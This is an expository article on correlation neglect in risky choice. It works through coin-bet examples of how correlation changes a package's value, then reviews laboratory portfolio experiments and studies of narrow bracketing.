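# Correlation Neglect in Individual Choice: Misjudging the Risk of Bundled Bets

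## Bundled bets, correlation and expected utility

Correlation neglect is the tendency to evaluate several gambles held together as if they were independent. Economists study it mostly in portfolio choice, where a person holds several assets at once and the worst losses come when those assets fall together. Many people, for example, invest heavily in their own employer's shares, so in a bad year for the firm they can lose their jobs and their savings at the same time. Eyster and Weizsäcker (2016), in *Correlation Neglect in Portfolio Choice*, point out that such habits are consistent with correlation neglect but also with many other explanations. Much of the evidence therefore comes from the laboratory, where the experimenter sets every probability and payoff.

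### States, payoffs and joint chances

Bet A pays 100 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. A state is one complete way the uncertainty can turn out, and it fixes the payoff of every gamble. Here the states are heads and tails. Several gambles held together form a package (or bundle, or portfolio). In each state, the package pays the sum of its gambles' payoffs.

Bet B, like bet A, pays 100 or nothing with equal chance. These chances are B's marginal distribution, which gives the chance of each payoff of one bet taken alone. The chances of each total from A and B also depend on how the two bets are related. If B pays on heads of the same coin as A, the pair is matched and pays 200 on heads and nothing on tails. If B pays on heads of a second coin, the bets are independent, and the pair pays 200 a quarter of the time, 100 half the time and nothing a quarter of the time.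 If B pays on tails of A's coin, the pair is hedged and always pays 100, because exactly one bet wins. The three pairs have the same marginal distributions but different joint distributions, which give the chance of each combination of payoffs.

Covariance measures how two gambles move together. It is the average, over the states, of the product of the two gambles' deviations from their own means. Bets A and B each have a mean of 50 and always land 50 above or below it, so their covariance is 2,500 in the matched pair, zero in the independent pair and −2,500 in the hedged pair. Dividing the covariance by the two gambles' standard deviations gives the correlation, which always lies between −1 and +1. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared deviation from the mean. For the three pairs, the correlations are 1, 0 and −1.

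Intermediate cases are also possible, and Dertwinkel-Kalt, Ebert and Köster (2023), in *On correlated lotteries in economic applications*, give a formula that covers them all. If two even-chance bets, A and B, have correlation ρ, the chance that both pay is 1/4 + ρ/4, and so is the chance that neither pays. The chance that only A pays is 1/4 − ρ/4, and the same is true for B.

### What a package is worth

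Under expected utility theory, people rank options by the probability-weighted average of the utility of their final payoffs, where utility is a number for how good each final sum is to the person. For someone with no other wealth whose utility is the square root of the money received, 100 has a utility of 10 and 200 has a utility of about 14.1, so the second hundred adds much less than the first. A person with utility of this shape is risk-averse, meaning they prefer receiving a gamble's average payoff for certain to taking the gamble.

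The certainty equivalent converts these utilities back into money. It is the sure sum the person finds exactly as good as the gamble. Bet A alone has an expected utility of 5, which is the utility of 25, so the person would trade A for a sure 25 even though A pays 50 on average.

The same steps give the value of each pair:

- Matched: half of 14.14 is 7.07, the utility of a sure 50.
- Independent: a quarter of 14.14 plus half of 10 is 8.54, the utility of about 72.9.
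- Hedged: the payoff is 100 for certain, so the pair is worth 100.

All three pairs pay 100 on average, and their values differ only because of how the bets move together. The differences are this large because the person has no other wealth. If the same person had 10,000 in the bank, the values would be about 99.75, 99.88 and 100, since a swing of 200 hardly matters to someone with that much.

### The definition of neglect

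The expected utility of a package of two gambles is the sum of u(x + y) × P(x, y) over all combinations of payoffs, where u is utility and P(x, y) is the chance that one gamble pays x while the other pays y. Someone who neglects correlation instead computes the sum of u(x + y) × P₁(x) × P₂(y), where P₁ and P₂ are the marginal distributions. Their only error is replacing the joint distribution with the product of the marginals. Zhang (2021) writes the model in this form in *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk*, and adds that such a person understands how to combine outcomes and looks for the best overall result, but misjudges how the risks depend on one another.

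Eyster and Weizsäcker describe the same neglect in terms of states. The person acts as if a separate draw of the state decided each asset's payoff. In the coin example, someone holding the matched pair acts as if each bet depended on its own coin. This person knows that each bet has an even chance, adds the payoffs correctly and has the same square-root utility as before, so they value every pair as if it were the independent pair.

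| Pair | Chance of 200 | Chance of 100 | Chance of 0 | Correlation | Correct value | Value under neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 50 | 72.9 |
| Independent | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| Hedged | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 100 | 72.9 |

Neglect thus overvalues the matched pair by about 23 and undervalues the hedge by about 27.

Correlation misperception is the wider term for any wrong belief about how gambles move together. Ellis and Piccione (2016), in *Correlation Misperception in Choice*, define it by behaviour: a person misperceives correlation if they are not indifferent between two portfolios that always pay the same. *Correlation Concern* (2021) adopts that definition. A person can misperceive correlation in this sense without believing that the gambles are fully independent. Ellis and Piccione begin with a passage from Michael Lewis's *The Big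 Short* about traders at Morgan Stanley who supposedly took the correlation among risky mortgage bonds to be 30 per cent when it was 100 per cent. They model such partly correct beliefs as a mixture, with some weight on the true joint distribution and the rest on independence. In the matched pair, a weight of 0.3 on the truth gives a perceived correlation of 0.3 and a value of about 65.5. The error is in the same direction as under full neglect, but smaller.

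### Which way the error goes

The variance of a total obeys a simple formula:

Var(X + Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) + 2 Cov(X, Y)

A person who neglects correlation drops the covariance term. Each coin bet has a variance of 2,500, so this person treats every pair as having a variance of 5,000, when the true variance is 10,000 for the matched pair and zero for the hedge. The person therefore underestimates a package's risk when the covariance is positive and overestimates it when the covariance is negative.

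For bets with only two outcomes the result holds for every risk-averse person, whatever the exact shape of the utility. It follows from the joint chances that Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues derive. Raising the correlation moves probability away from the mixed outcomes, where one bet wins and the other loses, and towards the outcomes where both win or both lose. In the coin example the true expected utility minus the neglectful one comes to

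(ρ/4) × [u(200) + u(0) − 2u(100)]

The bracket is negative for anyone who is risk-averse (about −5.9 with square-root utility), so neglecting correlation makes them overvalue the package when ρ is positive and undervalue it when ρ is negative. For someone who enjoys risk, the bracket is positive and both errors reverse.

With more than two outcomes, the sign of the correlation is a less reliable guide. Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues prove that the correlation coefficient determines the joint distribution if and only if both gambles have two outcomes. Two gambles with three outcomes each need four numbers. Suppose one bet on a die roll pays 0 on a one or two, 50 on a three or four, and 100 on a five or six. Another pays 100 on a three or four and nothing otherwise. Their covariance is zero, yet the second bet depends completely on the first. The package pays 0, 150 or 100 with equal chance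 and is worth about 55 under square-root utility. Someone who neglects the correlation values it at about 61, because they allow for a total of 200, which can never occur. Correlation neglect therefore has to be defined as assuming independence, since assuming zero correlation is too loose.

Eyster and Weizsäcker show how correlation neglect would also affect an investor who divides money between two assets to get the lowest possible variance. If the assets have the same average return and variances of 1 and 4, an investor who ignores covariance puts 80 per cent into the steadier one. If the covariance is 0.5, the right share is 87.5 per cent, so the investor has spread the money too evenly, expecting more benefit from diversification than there is. If the covariance is −0.5, the right share is 75 per cent, so the investor holds too little of the riskier asset and misses part of the hedge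 it offers. Eyster and Weizsäcker add that widespread neglect could leave hedging assets underpriced if better-informed traders do not correct the price. Their laboratory study of individual choices does not test this prediction about markets.

None of this affects a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average payoff, as long as the package is a simple sum. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, whatever the joint distribution, so the bracket in the formula above is zero. Ellis and Piccione show why the package must be a simple sum, using the example of a pool of debts that a bank cuts into tranches, or layers. If the coin bets are divided the same way, a senior claim takes the first 100 that the pair pays and a junior claim takes the rest. In the matched pair, each claim is worth 50 on average, but someone who assumes independence values the senior claim at 75 and the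 junior claim at 25. Both pairs of values add up to 100, so a risk-neutral buyer who neglects correlation prices the whole pair correctly but misprices both claims.

### Same payoffs, same choice

Monotonicity requires that a package paying at least as much as another in every state be at least as good. Two packages with identical payoffs must then be equally good, since each pays at least as much as the other. A share in an index fund and the right mixture of the underlying stocks should therefore be interchangeable, transaction costs aside. Ellis and Piccione give a case where a sensible person might not see such an equivalence. One bet pays $100 if tomorrow's high is below 30 degrees Celsius, and another pays $100 if it is at least 86 degrees Fahrenheit. Since 30 degrees Celsius equals 86 degrees Fahrenheit, the two bets together pay a sure $100. Someone who cannot convert between the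 scales may still prefer a plain $100 to the pair, or the reverse.

The hedged coin bets have the same structure, and neglect leads to a violation that costs money. Someone who neglects correlation values the hedged pair at 72.9, so they choose a sure 80 over it and end up 20 poorer whether the coin lands heads or tails. Economists call this a dominated choice, because another available option pays more in every state. Overvaluing the matched pair doesn't lead to a dominated choice. Someone who keeps that pair and refuses a sure 60 gives up the option that is better by their own utility, but the pair does pay more on heads.

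Expected utility is stricter than Monotonicity. It depends only on final payoffs and their probabilities, not on which gambles produced them or in which state each payoff arrives. A package that pays 200 on heads and nothing on tails is therefore exactly as good as one that pays 200 on tails and nothing on heads. If two sets of packages offer the same distributions of final payoffs, the best option in each set must have the same distribution, unless several options tie for best. For example, suppose a person chooses first between a sure 80 and the hedged pair, which always pays 100, and then between a sure 80 and a sure 100. An expected-utility maximiser who sees the correlation takes the 100 both times. A person who neglects it takes the 80 in the first choice and the 100 in the second.

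This lets experimenters test choices without guessing how much risk a person will tolerate. Eyster and Weizsäcker built their study on this test, using pairs of investment problems that offered the same payoffs through differently correlated assets. They note that the prediction holds for every rational preference relation, so an unusual taste for risk cannot explain why someone chooses differently in the two problems in a pair.

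### Double-counting information

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, use the term "correlation neglect" for a different mistake, counting the same information several times. For example, a reader might treat three newspaper stories based on one press-agency report as three independent confirmations. That reader ends up with a wrong estimate of some fact, whereas the person with the coin bets understands each bet correctly and misjudges only what the bets pay together.

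People who make one error do not necessarily make the other. Eyster and Weizsäcker argue that a report is informative only to someone who sees that it correlates with the truth, so a person who ignored every correlation would learn nothing from the news. They expect people to neglect some correlations much more than others. Someone who notices that two reports come from the same press agency may still fail to notice that two of their assets will fall on the same day.

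## Experiments that repackage the same payoffs

An older kind of experiment changes how assets move together and records whether people change their portfolios. Kroll, Levy and Rapoport (1988), in *Experimental Tests of the Separation Theorem and the Capital Asset Pricing Model*, had subjects divide money among three risky assets in up to 300 problems. Most subjects spread their money over several assets, but they did not respond to systematic changes in the variances and covariances of the returns. In a companion experiment with two risky assets, *Experimental tests of the mean-variance model for portfolio selection* (1988), a high percentage of the portfolios were inefficient, meaning that another portfolio offered the same average return with less variance. That percentage did not fall with experience.

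In *The Neglect of Correlation in Allocation Decisions*, Kallir and Sonsino (2009) asked subjects to divide money between two assets and to predict future returns. When the correlation turned negative, subjects' predictions changed drastically, but their allocations did not change significantly. They had therefore noticed the correlation but ignored it when they invested.

Portfolios did vary with the correlation in *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Portfolio Decisions* (Diao and Rieskamp, 2011), where 72 students invested over 30 periods in two stocks and a riskless bond. The correlation between the stocks was 0.8 for some students, zero for others and −0.8 for the rest, and the students could learn it only from the returns they saw. Feedback alone can't explain why this result differs from the 1988 one, because Eyster and Weizsäcker report that the subjects of Kroll and colleagues responded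 remarkably little to the returns they had earned.

### Why the older design needs assumptions about risk

An investor may keep the same portfolio after the correlation changes because they overlook the correlation, or because they do not mind the risk. Someone who is only slightly risk-averse should adjust only slightly. Even an investor who wants the lowest possible variance may need to adjust only a little. With variances of 1 and 4, reversing the sign of a covariance of 0.5 moves the variance-minimizing share by only 12.5 percentage points, and ordinary imprecision could hide a shift of that size. The experimenter therefore has to assume how risk-averse the subjects are before calling an unchanged portfolio a mistake.

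Gubaydullina and Spiwoks (2011), in *Correlation neglect, naïve diversification, and irrelevant information as stumbling blocks*, reduced this problem by giving every portfolio in a task the same average payoff, so that the least risky one is best for anybody who is risk-averse. Each subject chose a mix of four free shares. Share A paid 4 euros in a good year for its industry and nothing in a bad one, while share B paid 3 euros in a good year and 1 euro in a bad one. Any four shares pay 8 euros on average. Because A and B rise and fall together, mixing them doesn't reduce risk through diversification, and four B shares have the lowest variance.

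Of 47 students, 40 were risk-averse in a separate set of lottery choices, and each of these 40 did the task twice. They chose four B shares in only 24 of the 80 decisions. In 34 they took one A share and three Bs, and in 16 they split the shares evenly. When the two shares were independent and equally risky, an even split was best, and the same students chose it in 66 of 80 decisions.

Someone who wrongly treats A and B as independent, and wants the lowest variance, would choose one A and three Bs. The perceived variance of that mix is 13, against 16 for four Bs and 20 for an even split. One A and three Bs was the most common choice, which fits correlation neglect well. But a person who likes a little variety would choose the same mix, and the test still works only for people the experimenter has first classified as risk-averse.

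### The twinned problems

Eyster and Weizsäcker reversed the older design. They kept the available payoffs the same and changed only the assets that produced them, so they did not need to know participants' attitudes toward risk.

In *Correlation Neglect in Financial Decision-Making*, Eyster and Weizsäcker (2011) tested 148 students at the Technical University of Berlin, mostly undergraduates. They excluded two who broke the investment limits in one of the problems, which left 146. Each student divided 60 points between two assets in a series of problems on paper, with no feedback between problems. Each asset had a stated payoff in euros for each of four equally likely states, and two coin tosses at the end of the session decided the state. The instructions, which the paper prints in full, stressed that a single outcome determined the return of both assets. Before starting, every student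 had to answer three test questions correctly, one of which required adding the payoffs of two assets in the same state. About a tenth of the students needed help. At the end, each student drew a card that decided which of their 11 or 12 decisions would count for payment, on top of a fee of 5 euros.

Eight of the problems form four matched pairs, each with one problem where the two assets are independent and one where they are correlated. Choices 3 and 4 are the simplest pair. The payoffs are in euros for someone who puts all 60 points into the asset.

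| Problem | Asset | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 3 | E | 12 | 24 | 12 | 24 |
| Choice 3 | F | 12 | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| Choice 4 | G | 12 | 24 | 12 | 24 |
| Choice 4 | H | 12 | 18 | 18 | 24 |

E and F are independent. G is the same asset as E, and H is half E and half F, which gives G and H a correlation of about 0.71. A student who puts 40 points in E and 20 in F can get the same payoffs by putting 20 points in G and 40 in H, since the 40 points in H contain 20 of E and 20 of F. A student who prefers to hold more F than E cannot match that portfolio's payoff in every state in Choice 4. But swapping the amounts in E and F only swaps the payoffs of states 2 and 3, which are equally likely, so the student can still get the same probability of each final payoff.

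Every portfolio in both problems pays 12 in state 1 and 24 in state 4. The payoffs in states 2 and 3 always add up to 36, so a risk-averse person will want 18 in each. To get that, they would split their money evenly between E and F in Choice 3 and put all of it in H rather than G in Choice 4.

Someone who neglects the correlation treats G, with a variance of 36, and H, with a variance of 18, as independent. They would expect putting a third in G and two thirds in H to give a variance of 12, lower than that of H alone. In fact that mixture pays 12, 20, 16 and 24 in the four states, and its variance is 20, higher than that of H alone. A student who splits money equally between whatever assets are on offer makes a larger error in the same direction, with half in G. On average, the students put a share of 0.444 in G, or about 27 of their 60 points.

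### How the choices compared

Of the 146 students, 89 never chose matching portfolios in any of the four pairs, 37 did so in one pair, 16 in two, 3 in three and 1 in all four. For each pair, a statistical test rejects at the 0.001 level the hypothesis that students chose the same distribution of portfolios in both twins.

The next table shows the share of the 60 points that students put in the first-listed asset in each correlated problem. The best share is what a risk-averse person who sees the correlation would choose. For Choice 2, it is the share with the lowest variance, because risk aversion alone does not determine a unique answer there. The last column converts the students' choices in the independent twin into equivalent shares for the correlated problem, so a group that chose consistently would have equal numbers in the last two columns.

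| Problem | Correlation | Best share | Share under neglect | Equal split | Mean share chosen | Mean in the twin, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 2 | −0.71 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Choice 4 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Choice 6 | −0.55 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Choice 8 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.33 |

(Choice 6 required at least two thirds in the first asset, so an equal splitter could get no closer than 0.67.)

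With positively correlated assets, in Choices 4 and 8, correlation neglect and equal splitting both lead people to hold too much of the riskier asset, and the students' averages were far from the best share. With negatively correlated assets, the two habits shift the share in opposite directions, and the averages were close to the best share. But few students can have been aiming at the best share of 0.40 in Choice 2, because the same students chose a quite different portfolio when the same payoffs came from independent assets.

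The comparison between twins also assumes that students either satisfy expected utility theory or decide on each problem separately, which economists call narrow bracketing. Otherwise, since only one decision counts for payment, a student might weigh all the decisions together and choose different payoffs in the two twins.

### Neglect or equal splitting?

The 1/n rule divides money equally among the n options on offer. Benartzi and Thaler described it in 2001 among savers choosing funds in American-style workplace pension plans. According to Baltussen and Post's summary of this research in *Irrational Diversification*, savers with a short menu put roughly equal amounts into every fund, so the more share funds a plan offers, the more its members hold in shares. Huberman and Jiang later found that savers with longer menus pick a few funds, typically three out of thirteen, and split their money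 equally among those. Equal splitting can do well in real markets, but it ignores how assets move together, and in the twinned problems it leads to a different package in each twin.

Someone who neglects correlation still understands each asset's payoffs and puts less money into the riskier one, whereas someone who follows the equal-split rule needs only to count the assets. The twinned problems can distinguish the two habits because each implies a different gap between a student's choice in the correlated problem and their translated choice in its twin. The gaps below follow from the averages and predictions that Eyster and Weizsäcker report.

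| Pair | Mean gap | Gap under neglect | Gap under equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices 1 and 2 | +0.13 | −0.07 | +0.25 |
| Choices 3 and 4 | +0.32 | +0.33 | +0.50 |
| Choices 5 and 6 | −0.06 | +0.10 | −0.17 |
| Choices 7 and 8 | +0.22 | +0.11 | +0.25 |

Equal splitting correctly predicts the direction in all four pairs, while pure neglect does so only in the two pairs where both habits predict the same direction. Choice 1 also supports equal splitting. Its two assets are independent, so there is no correlation to neglect. To get the lowest variance, both someone who neglects correlation and someone who fully understands the problem would put 80 per cent into the steadier asset, but the students put in 51 per cent on average.

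Eyster and Weizsäcker's regressions fit this picture. Equal splitting alone explains 35 per cent of the variation in the individual gaps, neglect alone explains 21 per cent, and the two together explain 36 per cent. With both included, the gap predicted by neglect has a small, statistically significant coefficient of 0.18, compared with 0.56 for equal splitting. Neglect does better in a second regression, on the choices in the correlated problems, where its coefficient is 0.53 and that of equal splitting is 0.61. The correct answer has a coefficient of −0.13, which is the wrong sign. Each regression has 584 observations, but the predictions differ only between four problems, so the coefficients depend on little more than four averages and are less precise than they look.

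Eyster and Weizsäcker then estimated a model with two parameters that allows for mixtures of the two habits. The first, k, measures how much of the covariance a person takes into account, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. The second, l, measures how strongly the person reacts to differences in risk. The model raises each variance and covariance to the power l before the person picks the portfolio with the lowest perceived variance. With both parameters at 1, the person perceives risk correctly. With k at 0 and l at 1, the person perceives variances correctly but ignores covariance. With l at 0, all assets look equally risky, and the person splits the money equally.

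If all students are of one type, the best fit has k at 0 and l at 0.43. Such a person ignores covariance completely and plays down differences in variance. In Choice 4, this person treats the variances of 36 and 18 as about 4.7 and 3.5 and puts 43 per cent in G, close to the actual 44. The type also gives the right direction for the gap in all four pairs (+0.10, +0.43, −0.08 and +0.19). Eyster and Weizsäcker estimated it only from the correlated problems, so its fit to the gaps is a modest check on data they did not use in the estimation.

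Allowing for two types improves the fit significantly. About 91 per cent of students then belong to a type much like the one just described, and 9 per cent to a type that takes full account of covariance. Adding a third type of pure equal splitters, which would cover 30 per cent of students, does not improve the fit significantly. The estimated shares of neglectors and equal splitters depend heavily on which types the model includes. When Eyster and Weizsäcker permit only the three pure types, equal splitters make up 75 per cent of students and pure neglectors only 16 per cent.

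The share of students who take covariance into account stays at about a tenth in every version, so it is fairly secure that most of them ignored the correlation. It is much less clear that this was correlation neglect in the strict sense, in which people perceive each asset's own chances correctly. A person who hardly distinguishes a variance of 36 from one of 18 is either making a further error or using a shortcut that involves no beliefs about risk.

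### A second repackaging test

Baltussen and Post also repackaged payoffs, with subjects who knew much more about finance. Their 107 students of economics and financial economics had taken statistics and finance courses, and had to have passed a course on Markowitz's portfolio theory, which teaches how covariance determines a portfolio's risk. The lotteries had three equally likely scenarios and paid these amounts in euros:

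| Lottery | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | −50 | 25 | 125 | 33.3 |
| B2 | −25 | 0 | 75 | 16.7 |
| B4 | 50 | −75 | 25 | 0 |
| B5 | 0 | −25 | 75 | 16.7 |

In one task the students divided their money among B1, B2 and B4. B4 looks terrible on its own, but it pays when B1 loses. Three quarters in B1 and a quarter in B4 give −25, 0 and 100, which is never worse than B2 and pays 25 euros more in the third scenario. For any portfolio containing some B2, there is a mixture of B1 and B4 that first-order stochastically dominates it. With equally likely scenarios, this means that when the payoffs of each portfolio are listed from worst to best, the mixture pays at least as much at every position and more in at least one. Anyone who prefers more money to less should therefore choose the mixture, whatever their attitude to risk.

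In this task 78.5 per cent of the students chose a dominated portfolio. On average they could have raised their expected payoff by 3.76 euros, about a sixth of what they stood to earn, without worsening any place in the list. Baltussen and Post then replaced B4 with B5, which is half B1 and half B4. This adds no new portfolios and removes only those with more B4 than B1, which few students had wanted. Dominated choices fell to 49.5 per cent and the average loss to 1.73 euros. Of the 84 students who had chosen a dominated portfolio before, 34 now avoided one, while 3 of the other 23 switched to one.

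Baltussen and Post conclude that the students judged each lottery by its own payoffs, left out those that looked bad, and split their money evenly among the rest. Baltussen and Post call this a conditional 1/n rule because very few students split their money among all three lotteries (2.8 per cent with B4 on offer). With B5 on offer, 38 per cent of all students split their money equally between two lotteries. Half in B1 and half in B5 happens to be an efficient portfolio, equivalent to three quarters in B1 and a quarter in B4. So some of the improvement came because the same rule produced a better portfolio, and these students may have understood the hedge no better than before.

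### Choices between better and worse packages

Eyster and Weizsäcker added a few tasks after the main problems. One uses the fact that neglect can make one option appear to dominate another when it doesn't. Across three equally likely states, asset U pays 30, 20 and 12, and asset V pays 10, 12 and 30. The students could choose a package with 52 points in U and 8 in V, or a more balanced one with 26 in U and 34 in V.

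The U-heavy package pays 27.3, 18.9 or 14.4, and the balanced one pays 18.7, 15.5 or 22.2. The U-heavy package pays more on average (20.2 against 18.8) but has a lower worst payoff, so a cautious person can reasonably prefer the balanced one. Someone who treats U and V as independent imagines nine possible totals for each package instead of three. The worst total is then 11.7 for the U-heavy package and 10.9 for the balanced one. If each package's nine totals are ranked from worst to best, the U-heavy package's total is at least as high at every rank, so nobody who neglects the correlation and prefers more money to less should choose the balanced package.

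When the packages appeared as mixtures, 29 of 30 students chose the U-heavy one. Another 39 students saw the same packages as single assets with the payoffs already added up, and only 20 chose the U-heavy one, a difference significant at the 0.01 level. Equal splitting can hardly explain this, since it would push people towards the balanced package, which almost all the students rejected when it appeared as a mixture. This task gives the study's cleanest evidence for correlation neglect itself.

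A further variation gives less support for correlation neglect. Thirty-four students made the choice twice, each time with only one of the two packages written out as a single asset. The U-heavy package won 18 of 33 valid choices when it was the one written out, and 16 of 34 when the balanced package was. A neglector would still misjudge whichever package remained a mixture, although Eyster and Weizsäcker argue that neglect has no role in these versions and count the results as support. When only the U-heavy package is written out, a risk-averse neglector should still choose it, because the balanced package looks worse than it is. Neglect therefore does not explain why 15 of the 33 chose the balanced package. They may have noticed that U and V offset each other, or had some other reason.

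Neglect can also hide dominance that does exist. In Choice 11 the students divided their points among three assets:

| Asset | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 15 | 38 | 7 |
| V | 39 | 5 | 16 |
| W | 20 | 15 | 13 |

These are different assets from the U and V above. With 19 points in U and 41 in V, a student gets 31.40, 15.45 or 13.15, which beats W in every state. Putting any points in W is therefore a dominated choice. Moving all 60 points from W to a mix of one third U and two thirds V raises the average payoff by 4 euros. A student who neglects correlation might still want W for fear that U will pay 7 while V pays 5, a combination that cannot occur.

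On average the students put 25.7 per cent of their points in W. Eyster and Weizsäcker report that 84 of the 136 students, or 75 per cent, made the mistake of putting any points there, but 84 of 136 is 62 per cent. The 2011 version gives the same figures, so it is unclear whether the number should be 102 or the percentage should be 62.

Choice 12 has no such problem. Asset X pays 14, 22 and 12, asset Y pays 27, 5 and 16, and asset Z pays 18, 16 and 13. Two thirds in X and one third in Y beats Z in every state, though only by about 33 cents. Just 19 of 136 students put nothing in Z, so 86 per cent made a dominated choice. However, neither task can distinguish correlation neglect from equal splitting. An equal splitter puts a third of the money in the bad asset, and students' average shares of 25.7 and 29.3 per cent were not far below that.

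Choices 9 and 10 come closer to isolating the effect of neglect, which looks small there. Each offers two assets, one of which pays at least as much as the other in every state. In Choice 9 the better asset pays 16, 15, 20 and 21, and the worse one pays 14, 15, 19 and 18. A very cautious neglector might hold some of the worse asset, imagining that it could pay 19 while the better one pays 15. In Choice 10 the better asset pays at least 17 in every state and the worse one at most 17, so even a neglector has no reason to buy the worse one. Among 242 students, 38 per cent put something into the worse asset in Choice 9 and 31 per cent in Choice 10. The average share of the better asset was 85 per cent in Choice 9 and 88 per cent in Choice 10. The difference is statistically significant, but neglect seems to add only a few percentage points to mistakes that almost a third of the students made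 anyway. The cause of those mistakes is unknown, and it probably also explains some of the dominated choices in Choices 11 and 12.

### Noise, stakes and subjects

The count of matching portfolios is the most striking number in the study but one of its weakest pieces of evidence, because exact matching is difficult and sometimes impossible. A student who put 31 points into the first asset in Choice 1 would have had to put 15.5 points into the first asset in Choice 2, and the rules allowed only whole points. Somebody who understood the correlation perfectly but chose round numbers, or was off by a point or two, could easily fail to match in every pair. Eyster and Weizsäcker acknowledge that random deviations should not count as evidence of neglect, and rely instead on the direction of the gaps. But in Choice 4 the best share is zero, so even a random error makes the share too high. Random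 error explains less of the result in Choice 2, where students choosing at random would have averaged 0.25, half the permitted maximum, and the actual average was 0.38.

Mistakes in the main problems cost students very little. For someone with square-root utility and no other wealth, choosing the average portfolio in Choice 4 instead of the best one is equivalent to losing about five cents, and the decision had at most a one in eleven chance of counting. A student with savings would lose even less. All the assets in a pair have the same average payoff, so a risk-neutral student could choose anything in either twin without making a mistake. Eyster and Weizsäcker have to assume that each student has one best portfolio in each problem. If many were close to indifferent, they might have split their points more or less evenly because it was easy.

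Larger stakes reduce the errors but do not remove them. Kroll and colleagues found that performance improved when the reward rose tenfold. Baltussen and Post's students earned about 50 euros on average and could lose money they had brought with them, yet more than three quarters still chose a dominated portfolio when B4 was on offer. In an earlier trial without rewards that depended on the choices, Baltussen and Post had seen many errors of computation. Those errors largely disappeared once money was at stake, but the dominated portfolios did not. In Choice 11, the students gave up about a euro on average, which is harder to attribute to indifference than five cents.

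The subjects in the repackaging experiments were all students. They are probably better with numbers than most people, and many of Baltussen and Post's subjects had studied the theory the task required, so these samples may understate how often the general public ignores correlation. But people who invest their own savings have more time, and sometimes an adviser, and no experiment described here tests whether either helps.

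The two versions of Eyster and Weizsäcker's study use the same data, so the later one is not a replication. DIW Berlin issued the first as a discussion paper in 2011, and a library catalogue lists the 2016 version as a working paper from 2017. Baltussen and Post's article, accepted by the *Journal of Financial and Quantitative Analysis*, independently supports the basic finding that people choose differently when the same payoffs are packaged differently. It offers less support for correlation neglect as the explanation, since the students in its experiments seem to have ruled out assets one by one before combining any.

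## How correlation neglect differs from narrow bracketing and regret

Baltussen and Post's students came close to narrow bracketing, which means deciding on each gamble separately. Narrow bracketing and correlation neglect could explain many of the same choices, because both lead people to miss the way gambles offset one another. But someone who neglects correlation adds the gambles together and misjudges the chances of the totals, whereas a narrow bracketer never works out the totals.

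### Two decisions on one page

Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave the best-known demonstration of narrow bracketing in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked 150 students to imagine facing two decisions at the same time and to look at both before answering.

| Decision | Sure option | Chosen by | Gamble | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A: gain $240 | 84% | B: 25% chance to gain $1,000, otherwise nothing | 16% |
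| Second | C: lose $750 | 13% | D: 75% chance to lose $1,000, otherwise nothing | 87% |

Of the students, 73 per cent chose A and D, which together give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. Only 3 per cent chose B and C, which together give a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750. The chances are the same, but B and C pay $10 more or lose $10 less. When Tversky and Kahneman offered these two totals to another 86 students, all of them took the better one. They explain the first result by a common pattern in which people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. The students applied this pattern to each decision separately, without combining the two.

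Correlation neglect cannot explain the choice of A and D. That pair, like B and C, combines a sure sum with a gamble. A sure sum is independent of any gamble, so someone who assumes independence gets both totals right and, if they prefer more money to less, never chooses A and D. The two decisions therefore test for narrow bracketing but not for correlation neglect.

Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated the test with 190 people, mostly students, at University College London. They divided the dollar amounts by 100 and paid in pounds, so A was a sure gain of £2.40. They emailed participants the day before to say that each would receive £22 for attending, so that losing some of this money would feel more like a real loss.

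| Version | Participants | Chose A and D | Chose B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two decisions, small real stakes | 53 | 28% | 11% |
| Two decisions, small hypothetical stakes | 44 | 34% | 9% |
| Two decisions, large hypothetical stakes | 48 | 54% | 8% |
| One decision among the four totals, small real stakes | 45 | 0% | 38% |

The last row is the most informative because nobody chose the dominated total once the experimenters had done the adding, even though the four available totals were the same as in the first row. In the first row, 40 per cent of participants took both gambles, B and D. Either a narrow bracketer or someone who looked at the totals and liked risk could make that choice, so 28 per cent is not an estimate of how many people bracket narrowly.

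Rabin and Weizsäcker also surveyed a representative sample of Americans about hypothetical choices with larger amounts. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem, 66 per cent of those who saw two decisions chose A and D, compared with 6 per cent of those who saw the four totals. In another problem, the dominated combination paid nothing or lost $1,000 with equal chances, while the better one won $100 or lost $1,000. About half of those who saw two decisions chose the dominated combination, but so did 29 per cent of those who saw the totals. Narrow bracketing cannot explain the choices of that 29 per cent, and Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation. They fitted a statistical model to the survey and estimated that people bracketed narrowly in about 89 per cent of decisions, assuming that all respondents have the same attitude to risk.

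### Who can be led into a dominated combination

People can make this mistake even if they treat gains and losses alike. The person in the coin-bet examples has square-root utility and no other wealth. A bet that pays 100 or nothing with equal chances is worth 25 to them, 25 less than its average payoff. A second bet, which pays 200 or 100 with equal chances, is worth about 145.7, only 4.3 less than its average. A narrow bracketer with this utility will therefore take a sure 26 over the first bet, and the second bet over a sure 145. Together, these choices pay 126 or 226. The opposite choices, the first bet and the sure 145, pay 145 or 245 with the same chances.

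Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that some such pair of independent choices exists for every narrow bracketer except a person with constant absolute risk aversion, whose discount for risk stays the same when every payoff of a gamble rises by a fixed sum. This person would make the same choice about one bet whether or not they considered the other, independent bet, so ignoring it does no harm.

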